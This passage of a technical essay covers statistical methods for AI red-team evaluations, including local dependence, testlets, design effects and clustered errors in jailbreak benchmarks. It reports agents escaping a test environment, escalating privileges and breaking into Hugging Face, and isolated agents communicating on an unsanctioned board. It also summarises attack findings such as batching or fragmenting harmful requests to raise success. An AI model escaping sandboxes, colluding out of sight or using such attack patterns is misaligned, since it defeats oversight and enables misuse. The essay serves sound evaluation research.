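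Estimates are also least precise where the scale most stretches differences in score. If all 1,000 items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 failures and 1.0 for the model with one. A model whose true failure rate is one in a thousand will have no failures in 37% of runs and two or more in 26%. Models scoring 0.998 and 0.999 differ by a single response, and a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand would give a perfectly safe model an average score of 0.999.

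The prior can hide this uncertainty. Spagliardi and colleagues use the formula

SE = 1 / √(1 + Σⱼ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ))

in which the 1 comes from the prior and the sum from the items. Even a model that had answered no items would get a standard error of 1. When the items contribute little, as they do near the ceiling, much of the apparent precision is an assumption about how models are distributed.

Adding harder items would help more than changing the formula. With a discrimination of 1, it takes about 38 items with a difficulty five units below a model's θ to give as much information as one item at the model's own level. The range from 1.19 to 6.06 is good evidence that the safest of the 67 models differ from the least safe, but weak evidence about how the safest models rank among themselves.

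### What the difficulty belongs to

Red-team testers often combine an objective with an attack method and then ask a judge for a verdict. The estimated difficulty therefore belongs to the combination, whereas in a school test it belongs to the question.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* includes the same requests with and without attacks. Without an attack, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range across categories narrowed to between 14.78% and 22.66%. The largest increase in any category was 15.11 percentage points, but in one category the rate fell by 2.64 points. An attack can lower the rate if the model can't decode the disguised request, if it detects the disguise, or if the judge can't read the disguised answer. The results don't show which of these happened.

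The objective still affects difficulty when the safeguards around a model change. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined whether different safeguards let the same harmful behaviours through. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding one guard model that blocked almost everything. It fell to 0.171 after controlling for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard. Most of the similarity therefore came from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. The paper attributes this to the target model and the benchmark together, so it doesn't show that an objective has a fixed difficulty for every model.

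Analysts can separate these influences with a *many-facet* model, which gives each its own term. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one to separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of its rater. A version for red teaming might be

ln(P(safe) / P(unsafe)) = θ − b − c − s

where b is the difficulty of the objective, c the strength of the attack, and s the severity of the judge. With θ = 2, b = 0.5, c = 1 and s = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.2, and the chance of a safe verdict is 55%. A weaker attack with c = −1 raises that chance to 90%.

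To estimate these terms separately, testers must try the same objectives with several attacks and have several judges score the same responses. If every row pairs a different objective with a different attack, nobody can tell whether a hard item has a hard objective or a strong attack. The formula also assumes that an attack helps equally with every objective, which the MLCommons results make doubtful. If it doesn't, each pairing of an objective and an attack needs its own difficulty. In a multi-objective record, difficulty may also depend on which other objectives are present.

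Judges vary too, and they change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of 12 judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale. Severity shifted in all five of the study's comparisons between versions of a judge, by as much as 133 points. These results come from essay marking rather than safety scoring, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six jailbreak evaluation methods differed substantially in their agreement with human labels even when they used the same underlying model.

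Changing the judge can raise the measured ASR without changing how models rank. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ASR rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model, from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini, and from 2.8% to 3.6% for a DeepSeek model. But someone who calibrated the items with the first judge and scored a new model with the second would mistake some of the second judge's greater strictness for a lack of safety in the model.

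### Whether difficulty survives translation and new models

Difficulty carries over between languages better than discrimination does. Dhar and colleagues tested about 100 models on maths questions in 11 languages and knowledge questions in seven. Under the two-parameter model, the average correlation between languages was just under 0.5 for difficulty and about 0.1 for discrimination. Noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation for discrimination, since discrimination estimates for the maths questions correlated at 0.61 between random halves of the models within one language.

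After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the maths items and 32% of the knowledge items were significantly easier or harder than in English. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, meaning that an item is harder for one group than another even when their members have the same level of the trait.

Zhang and colleagues found similar shifts in harmful requests. They divided a prompt's difficulty into its difficulty in English, a shift shared by all prompts in another language, and a shift specific to that prompt in that language. Some of the largest specific shifts came from translation errors, such as a request about hot-wiring a car that became one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in these shifts.

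A new generation of models that resists every attack better has a higher θ, which the test should detect. The calibration stops being valid when some items become easier relative to others, for instance when a developer has trained the model to resist one well-known attack. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites evidence from earlier studies that updates make models fail some items they used to pass, even while the average improves. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of open models on five trust benchmarks and found that scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, with nearly half of the changes for the worse. Those are changes in overall scores, so they don't show whether the items kept their relative difficulty.

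Few studies test stability directly. *RIDE* (2025) added two and then five models to a calibration of maths problems based on 35, and the difficulty rankings barely changed, as expected when at least 35 of the 40 models are the same. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test by leaving out whole families of models and predicting their responses. They measured accuracy by how often a prediction ranked a safe response above an unsafe one, where guessing gives 0.5. IRT scored 0.834, but a simple lookup of how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language scored higher, at 0.863. Both methods beat guessing, so some prompts do stay harder than others for unfamiliar models.

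Analysts detect and correct for shifts in difficulty using *anchors*, items that they believe have kept the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 of their 315 prompts as anchors and tested the selection method on simulated data. When half the prompts had shifted, only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts if equal numbers had become easier and harder, but 60% were if all the shifts were in the same direction, which is worse than choosing at random. A developer who trains on a published red-team dataset could cause this kind of one-sided shift, and analysts using the calibration would then mistake easier items for a safer model.

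## Links between results and the number of independent tests

Fisher information adds up across items, and margins of error shrink as results accumulate, only if the results are independent. Results for two objectives in the same record are often not independent, because whatever leads a model to comply with one may also lead it to comply with the other. Testers who count them as independent will overstate the precision of their estimates.

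### Local dependence and clustering

Two items are *locally independent* if, among models with the same θ, the result on one item carries no information about the result on the other. For items scored safe or unsafe, this means

P(both safe | θ) = P(item 1 safe | θ) × P(item 2 safe | θ)

where the bar means "given". *Local dependence* is any departure from this equation. Say a model has an 80% chance of responding safely to each of two requests. If the results are locally independent, it responds safely to both 64% of the time. If it does so 75% of the time, the results are linked, with a correlation of 0.69.

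*Clustering* in a sample is a different problem. It concerns how much one model's ASR would change if testers drew a new set of attacks. In a dataset with many attack templates and ten requests per template, a model might respond safely 95% of the time on half the templates and 45% of the time on the other half. Results from the same template would then have a correlation of 0.30, because one successful attack suggests that the template is strong. The items can still be locally independent. If other models also fail more often on the same templates, calibration gives those items a higher difficulty, and the correlation disappears once difficulty is taken into account.

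Clustering widens the margin of error on an ASR when the tester wants to generalise beyond the templates in the dataset. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that says whether clustering matters depends on how researchers draw the sample, not on correlation alone. A tester who cares only about the templates in the dataset can ignore the error that comes from choosing them.

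Local dependence affects the estimates of θ and of the item properties. The extreme case is an item that appears twice. With a = 1 and b = 0, each copy has 0.25 of Fisher information at θ = 0, so the formula gives a total of 0.50 and a standard error of 1.4. If the model always responds to both copies in the same way, the second adds no information and the correct standard error is 2. Near-copies can also look unusually discriminating, because their results agree and pull the estimate of θ towards whatever they share. A program that picks items for their discrimination may therefore pick several copies of the same test.

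### What links results in red-team data

| What the results share | How it links them |
|---|---|
| A conversation | The model's earlier answers remain in its context and affect its later ones |
| A template | A model trained to resist the template resists every request placed in it |
| An objective | Rewordings and translations of one request tend to succeed or fail together |
| An attack method | One weakness, such as poor handling of disguised text, exposes many objectives |
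| A judge | A judge that misclassifies one style of answer repeats the error wherever that style appears |
| An early refusal | A model that has refused once may go on to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered |

These links produce local dependence only if their effect varies between models or between runs. A template that makes every request harder by the same amount for every model just raises the difficulty of its items. But if one developer has trained its models against that template and another hasn't, the first developer's models will do better than their θ predicts on all ten requests, and the second's will do worse.

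Even within a single model, an early refusal can link results in a way that no property of the individual items explains. The model may detect the first harmful request in one run and refuse everything that follows, but fail to detect it in another run and comply with several requests.

Links between results can also be negative. A model might answer the mildest of three requests and refuse the others, so one success makes another less likely. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation in their own data before they correct for it.

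### Finding linked items with Q3

The standard check comes from Wendy Yen, who introduced it in *Effects of Local Item Dependence...* (1984). An analyst first fits an item response model and computes a residual for each response, which is the result minus the predicted probability:

dₘⱼ = xₘⱼ − Pⱼ(θₘ)

If the predicted probability of a safe response was 0.8, a safe response has a residual of 0.2 and an unsafe one has a residual of −0.8. Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation between their residuals across all the models. Q3 is high when the same models do unexpectedly badly on both items.

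Unlike an ordinary correlation, Q3 correlates what remains after subtracting the predicted score from each response. Raw scores on two good items about unrelated harms will correlate across models because safer models pass both. The subtraction removes that shared influence and leaves whatever θ fails to explain. Even with no local dependence, Q3 averages slightly below zero, at about −1/(n − 1) for a test of n items, because the analyst estimated θ from the same responses. Analysts often treat values above 0.2 as a warning of local dependence.

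That cut-off works poorly with the small numbers of models in safety research. With 77 models, as in some of the calibrations by Spagliardi's team, a correlation between unrelated residuals has a standard error of about 0.11. A 400-item benchmark has 79,800 pairs of items, and about 3,000 of them would exceed 0.2 by chance alone. It makes more sense to check links the tester already has reason to suspect, such as those between objectives in the same record. A dataset of 100 records with five objectives each has only 1,000 such pairs, and the tester can compare their average Q3 with the average for pairs from different records.

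A high average still doesn't show why results are linked. Results for five fraud objectives in one record may be linked because the objectives share a conversation or because resistance to fraud is a separate trait. To distinguish these explanations, the tester also needs pairs of fraud objectives from different conversations. If results for those pairs are linked just as strongly, the cause is the separate trait, which is a problem of dimensionality.

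### Analysing a record as a testlet

Wainer and Kiely (1987), in *Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed building tests from *testlets*, groups of related items that developers write and administer as a unit. A familiar example is a reading passage followed by several questions. A record with several objectives has the same structure.

The simplest approach is to analyse the number of safe responses in each record with Masters' partial credit model, but this discards information about which objective failed.

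Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, kept the separate results and added a term for the group. In the notation used here, their two-parameter version amounts to

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b + γ)))

where γ (gamma) is how much safer than usual a particular model is on a particular record. It averages zero across models, and the analyst estimates its variance from the data. A variance of zero gives back the ordinary two-parameter model. A large variance means that results in the record are strongly linked.

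For example, take a model with θ = 1 and two objectives with a = 1 and b = 0. If γ is 1.5, the model has a 92% chance of handling each objective safely, and if γ is −1.5, it has a 38% chance. When the two values of γ are equally likely, each objective has a 65% chance of being handled safely overall. If the results were independent, both would be safe 42% of the time, but here both are safe 50% of the time.

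The model fits red teaming imperfectly because it gives every objective in a record the same γ, whereas a refusal in a conversation can affect only later requests. It also requires either enough tested models to estimate a variance for each record or an assumption that all records share one variance. But it accounts for most of the false precision, and the tester can use its variance estimate to judge how serious the problem is.

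Ignoring testlets makes a test look more reliable than it is. *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests* (Sireci, Thissen and Wainer, 1991) showed this on reading tests built from four passages, where the usual item-by-item calculations substantially overestimated reliability.

An invented test shows how the error arises. It has 24 questions, six on each of four passages. General ability accounts for 20% of the variance in a question's score, a test-taker's particular strength on one passage accounts for 10%, and noise accounts for the other 70%. The variance of the average score, on a scale where one question has a variance of 1, is

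0.20 + 0.10/4 + 0.70/24 = 0.254

General ability contributes 0.20 of this, so the true reliability is 0.20/0.254, or 0.79. Cronbach's alpha, the usual formula, estimates the contribution of ability from the average covariance between questions. The covariance is 0.20 for questions on different passages and 0.30 for questions on the same passage, with an average of 0.222 over all pairs. Alpha is therefore 0.87, which implies that error makes up 13% of the variance when it actually makes up 21%. If the analyst treats each passage as a single item, only the covariance between passages counts, and alpha is 0.79.

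### What safety calibrations have checked

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report no test of local dependence for their eight benchmarks. They fit statistical models with up to four traits, which would account for broad links between items but not for links confined to a few items. A permutation test on their item-level data found at most 22 dimensions. Small groups of linked items could produce extra dimensions, but so could noise. The researchers note that such tests overcount dimensions when items far outnumber the models tested.

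They also argue that errors in each benchmark's θ should have little effect on their factor analysis, because every benchmark has at least 200 items. This argument is weaker for AdvBench, one of the eight benchmarks, because many of its 520 requests repeat the same few behaviours.

Spagliardi and colleagues don't test for local dependence either. They checked that ranking models by θ gave nearly the same order as ranking them by raw score, and that the fitted model reproduced the average result on each item, with a typical error between 0.008 and 0.038. Neither check can reveal links between results. If 80% of models respond safely to each of two items, the averages are the same whether the same models fail both items or different models fail each.

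Capability researchers have gone somewhat further in checking for links between items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a fit statistic called M2, which compares predictions with results for pairs of items as well as single ones. The paper's error index ranged from 0.044 to 0.069 on five benchmarks, and values below 0.08 count as acceptable. Widespread links would have raised the index, but a few pairs can be strongly linked even when the overall figure is good.

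A newer method looks directly at what remains after overall performance and difficulty. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and fit

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − distance

where P is the probability of a correct answer, β is how easy the item is, and the distance runs from the model to the item on the map. Items that the same models find unexpectedly easy end up close together.

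One study mapped 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. One set of navigation puzzles split into two groups, 145 with the correct answer "No" and 105 with the correct answer "Yes". The models apparently differed in how readily they gave each answer, and this linked puzzles that might otherwise have little in common. Two models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers, but removing the estimated effect of answer type moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

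A map like this could help testers find links they didn't suspect in red-team data, such as a group of items that a judge misscores for the same reason. The scoring method can also create links. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the scoring used option labels such as A and B than when it used the text of the options.

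For records with several objectives, the testlet model is a better starting point than a two-dimensional map. The map captures broad patterns but has no term for results that share a conversation. It also gives every item the same discrimination, which the safety data don't support. Luo's team tested the map only on capability benchmarks, with seven times as many models as the largest safety calibration used.

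### The design effect

Testers who report only an ASR can skip item response theory and correct the margin of error directly. Suppose a dataset has n results in groups of m. Each result has variance σ², and any two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ (rho), the *intra-cluster correlation*. The variance of the total is nσ² plus ρσ² for every ordered pair of results that share a group. Each result has m − 1 partners, which makes n(m − 1) such pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

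Var(ASR) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent results. The second is the *design effect*, the amount by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would carry the same information.

With 100 conversations, five objectives in each, and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4. The 500 results are therefore equivalent to about 147 independent ones. If the ASR is 0.2, the ordinary standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 0.018. Correcting for the design effect multiplies this by √3.4, giving 0.033. The 95% margin of error grows from 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

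Adding more objectives to each conversation soon stops helping:

| Objectives per conversation | Results from 100 conversations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 147 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 161 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.6, or about 167, however many objectives the tester adds. Additional objectives in a conversation provide some extra information, but much less than a new conversation would.

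Splitting a record into rows does not create independent evidence. A tester who collects 500 verdicts from 100 conversations should keep them in separate rows for other reasons, but there are still only 100 conversations. Sending each objective in its own conversation removes the links that came from the shared conversation, but links from a common template or judge remain.

When every conversation has the same number of objectives, the tester can easily get the correct standard error without estimating ρ. The tester scores each conversation by the share of its objectives that succeeded, then computes an ordinary standard error from the 100 shares, which again gives 0.033. This avoids what biologists call *pseudoreplication*, counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units.

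Repeated attempts at one objective also form a cluster, and their results can be very highly correlated. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues resent the same requests to 16 model endpoints, the verdict on Do-Not-Answer items changed in a median of 2.8% of cases. If 10% of responses were unsafe, that rate would imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.84, and ten runs of a request would be equivalent to 1.2 independent results. On TruthfulQA, whose automated judge scores answers by their similarity to reference answers, the verdict changed in 25% of cases. The lower correlation there may come largely from the judge's sensitivity to small changes in wording.

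### Clustered standard errors

Real datasets rarely have groups of equal size, and ρ may differ between them. *Clustered standard errors* handle both by working from the observed results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for language model evaluations. His formula is, apart from a small-sample adjustment,

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c (Σᵢ (s_ic − s̄))² )

where s_ic is the i-th result in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average. The calculation adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each total, and adds the squares. If the results in a cluster all fall on the same side of the average, their deviations pile up before squaring and the standard error grows. If they fall on both sides, they partly cancel.

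In the earlier example of ten conversations with three objectives each, one conversation had two successes, four had one and five had none. The clustered standard error is 0.070, slightly below the ordinary 0.073, because the successes were spread across conversations. If the same six successes had filled two conversations, the ASR would still be 20%, but the clustered standard error would be 0.126.

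Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. The last column below shows an approximate effective sample size calculated from the ratio between them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
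| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent evidence. Both have several questions per passage, so the format alone doesn't show how strong the clustering is. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each translated into ten languages, much as a red-team dataset might contain ten rewordings of each objective. Its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

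An analyst who tests two models on the same records should apply the clustered formula to the difference between their results on each objective. The effect of a record that is hard for both models then mostly cancels out. If a record is hard for only one model, the formula counts it as one disagreement instead of five.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, because the analyst is estimating a variance from a handful of totals. They tend to be too small. Didenko and colleagues, drawing on a review by the econometricians Cameron and Miller, give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, they say, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. A dataset with 500 results from ten attack templates has only ten clusters if the tester wants to draw conclusions about templates in general.

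In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of clustered datasets with between 3 and 100 questions and checked how often each method's interval contained the true score. Neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the right coverage in small datasets. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, gave the right coverage at every size.

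That comparison favours the Bayesian method, since the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that didn't match the method's prior, its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the standard methods. The broader advice seems sound, at least for datasets with a few dozen records.

The standard error formulas also fail when no attack succeeds. Every deviation from the average is then zero, so both the ordinary and the clustered standard error are zero. This would imply that a model with no failures in ten conversations is certain never to fail. Testers need a different method in this case, such as an exact upper limit for independent results or a Beta model for clustered ones.

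### Counting trials in published evaluations

HarmBench counts 58 distinct behaviours in the 520 rows of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On average, each behaviour appears about nine times in different words. If a model refuses all 520 requests and the results are independent, its true failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If requests for the same behaviour always succeed or fail together, the evidence amounts to 58 results, and the upper limit is 5.0%. The correct limit lies between these two values, and calculating it requires knowing ρ, the correlation between results for the same behaviour.

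This affects a more optimistic assessment of the benchmark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how many prompts a clean result needs before it supports a claim of safety. For a harm rate of 1%, the answers are

- 138 prompts to halve the odds that the true rate is 1% and not 0.5%;
- 299 prompts to keep the chance that a model with a 1% rate gets a clean result below 5%;
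- 458 prompts to cut those odds tenfold.

Kaur concludes that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, meets all three requirements, but the calculation assumes approximately independent trials. With nine requests per behaviour, the effective sample size would fall below 458 at a ρ of 0.02, below 299 at 0.10, and below 138 at 0.35.

Kaur gives the design effect as the standard correction for correlation between prompts. For instance, with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, a benchmark's effective sample size is 29% of its nominal size. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The thresholds for AdvBench above are therefore approximate. Modelling the clustering directly would give better thresholds, but it would still show that correlation makes clean results more likely for an unsafe model.

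In a second case from Kaur's paper, the result depends on which unit the developer counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts in which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The rate per response may be more relevant because users receive responses, but the card doesn't give enough data to calculate it.

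If the card counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so even repeated responses to a successful prompt varied. In a preliminary review of nine published safety disclosures, Kaur found none that reported how strongly results were linked.

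The same paper counts an adaptive attack, in which a human or automated attacker adjusts each request in light of the last response, as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred requests. To run a second independent trial, testers must restart the procedure with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. This rule is clearly right when all the requests pursue one objective. If a campaign pursues five distinct objectives, however, counting it as one trial is equivalent to assuming that ρ is 1, which may be too strict. With a ρ of 0.6, the five results would be worth about 1.5 trials.

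A campaign counted as one trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 independent prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

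Separate runs are independent only if they are actually isolated from one another. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

Attacks can overlap, just as prompts can. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of serious misuse. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

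Sixty-three successful attacks need not mean 63 separate weaknesses, since many may be variations on one idea. When the team estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, it therefore discounts attacks that share techniques. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they have in common divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique that every attack uses. Two attacks with three techniques each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. The effective number of attacks is

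N_eff = (Σ w)² / (wᵀRw)

where w holds a weight for each attack, based on its chance of passing the tests for a universal jailbreak, and R is the table of overlaps. If n attacks have equal weights and every pair has the same overlap r, this becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the effective sample size from the design effect with r in place of ρ. Ten attacks with an overlap of 0.5 count as 1.8.

The correction is a sensible way to count distinct weaknesses, but it is harder to justify in the cost estimate. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker tries candidates in random order, so the expected number of tries before the first success depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are to one another.

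The overlap is also based on the attacks' techniques, not their results. Two attacks with no technique in common may both fail because of the same output filter, and two that share most of their techniques may succeed on different requests. A tester who has kept the verdict for every attack on every request can measure the correlations between results directly.

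## When a record should hold several objectives

Merging objectives discards information, changes the difficulty of a record and links results that would otherwise be separate, so a dataset builder needs a good reason to do it. The strongest case for multi-objective records rests on four premises:

1. Attackers sometimes pursue several harms at once.
2. AI agents carry out long tasks, and the harm may lie in the whole task rather than in any one step.
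3. A model may respond differently to a request that arrives with others than to the same request alone.
4. Long conversations are expensive, and running a new one for each objective multiplies the cost.

If all four premises are true, a dataset with only single-objective records would miss some real failures and cost more than necessary. Each premise has some merit, but most of them support a weaker conclusion.

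### How far each premise goes

A tester can use single-objective records to estimate the risk from an attacker with several aims. A fraudster may well want both a phishing email and a matching fake website, for example, and the tester can measure the success rate for each request and combine the two. This fails only if a request's chance of success depends on the other requests made with it. Without that dependence, the fact that an attacker may have several aims is little reason to put several objectives in one record.

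Real incidents can also seem to involve more objectives than they do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, so this isn't a case of a user misusing a model. They escaped their test environment, exploited vulnerabilities, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. OpenAI reported that they were looking for test solutions, while METR's investigation concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, all of these steps served a single objective.

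The premise about agents has better evidence. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, wrote harmful and benign requests for 52 kinds of task, each in six Korean forms that differ in cues such as politeness and authority. Three Qwen3 models gave no detectably unsafe responses when they had no tools. With tools, all three committed safety violations, most often when the request sounded urgent. A tester who read only chat replies would have missed these violations. But this supports running the whole task, which usually has one harmful aim, so the record needs to be long but doesn't need several objectives.

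A harmful question can be much more likely to succeed when it is batched with harmless ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, placed one harmful question in a batch with 11 harmless ones. Under identical instructions, the harmful question succeeded 1% to 3% of the time alone and 52% to 66% of the time in the batch, across four models that included GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A dataset of lone requests can't reveal this weakness. But each of those batches had only one harmful objective, and the success rate fell when the team replaced harmless questions with harmful ones and kept the batch at 12.

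| Harmful questions in a batch of 12 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 32% | 0% |

If these rates count questions, or batches with at least one success, then putting harmful questions together made each one less likely to succeed. If they count only batches in which every harmful question succeeded, part of the drop is expected, because GPT-5.3-Chat would fall from 52% to 27% even if the questions succeeded independently. Its 9% rate is still well below that.

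In this study, the other requests in a record did affect whether a harmful request succeeded, but the effect is a reason not to merge harmful requests. A tester who put three harmful requests in every record could have reported that GPT-5.3-Chat was safe, even though a single harmful request among harmless ones would have succeeded about half the time.

How much money is saved by combining objectives in one record depends on who does the attacking. One run of AgentHarm's public test set cost $1 to $4 with GPT-4o in September 2024 and took about ten minutes, so merging its tasks would save almost nothing. Human attackers cost much more, and Knight and colleagues note that they may spend hours finding a single vulnerability. Even then, correlation between results from the same conversation limits the saving. If the correlation is 0.6, three objectives in one conversation provide as much information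 as about 1.36 independent ones, so adding the two extra objectives is worthwhile only if it raises the cost of the conversation by less than 36%.

Continuing from a saved conversation also takes less work than starting again. If a long conversation builds up to a harmful request, a tester with access to the full message history can save it just before the request and continue it in separate copies, one per objective. The copies share an opening, so their results are still linked, but a refusal in one can't affect the others.

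A more general defence is that safety has many parts. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% define what they measure as a composite. They advise developers to measure the components separately, but accept that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate. This advice supports combining scores after the test, which single-objective records allow.

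### Steps, independent harms and combinations

Part of the appeal of multi-objective records comes from treating three different structures as one.

| Structure | Example | What to score | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps toward one harm | An agent finds a passport forger, then writes to place an order | The whole task | Whether the agent completed the harm, with the share of steps as a second figure |
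| Several independent harms | A phishing email and a fake medical certificate | Each objective, in its own record where possible | A rate for each, or the share that succeeded |
| Harm that arises only in combination | Facts about someone's routine that are harmless singly but together help a stalker | The combined result | One verdict on the whole |

Removing one part of a record shows how its parts are related. The fake certificate is just as harmful without the phishing email, so the two are independent. Searching for a forger gets the attacker nothing without the order, so the search is a step toward it. The stalker's information is harmless if one or two of the facts are missing, so the harm comes from combining them.

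Only independent harms give a record more than one objective, however many parts the request has.

Splitting a combination into separate records would remove the harm that the tester wants to measure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on several versions of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. One version stated the request outright in the text. The others spread it over two, three or four fragments, none of which contained the complete request. Every version ended with the same neutral question. The table gives the average share of safe outcomes.

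| Surrounding text | Stated outright | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Models varied widely around these averages. With four fragments and no surrounding text, GPT-oss-120b was safe 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%. These figures may overstate the models' safety, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the response full marks for fulfilling the original request. A model that tried to help but misunderstood the fragments did not count as a failure. A tester who had scored each fragment in its own row would probably have found nothing wrong with any model.

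Separate records are the default for independent harms. If the harms must share a record, for instance because the tester is studying realistic conversations, each needs its own verdict. Some current judging instructions would not provide this. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, tells its judge to mark a whole response unsafe if it contains a single highly harmful sentence. This rule is sensible when a response concerns one objective, but when it concerns two, an "unsafe" verdict doesn't show whether the attacker achieved one or both.

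Publishing two summary figures recovers some of the lost detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups its prompts in threes, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and reports both the average share of safe responses and the share of groups in which all three responses are safe. If 90% of responses are safe, the second figure can range from 70%, when every failure falls in a different group, to 90%, when every group with a failure fails on all three prompts. Together, the two figures show how strongly the failures cluster. The same pair would work for records with three objectives.

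### AgentHarm's graded tasks

AgentHarm is the clearest example of several steps toward one harm. Each of its 110 base tasks requires two to eight distinct tools, usually in a particular order. The harm score is the share of hand-written checks that a run passes. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether a phishing email is plausible, not whether the whole run was harmful. Andriushchenko and colleagues also record refusals separately and give each harmful task a benign counterpart on the same topic.

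They tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with and without a simple jailbreak template. A selection of the results:

| Model | Attack | Harm score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | None | 82.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | Template | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 13.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Template | 68.7% | 16.7% |

The separate refusal rate and the benign twins show that the template removed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals without making it noticeably worse at the work, which a single success rate could not have shown. On the tasks it didn't refuse under attack, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the benign twins.

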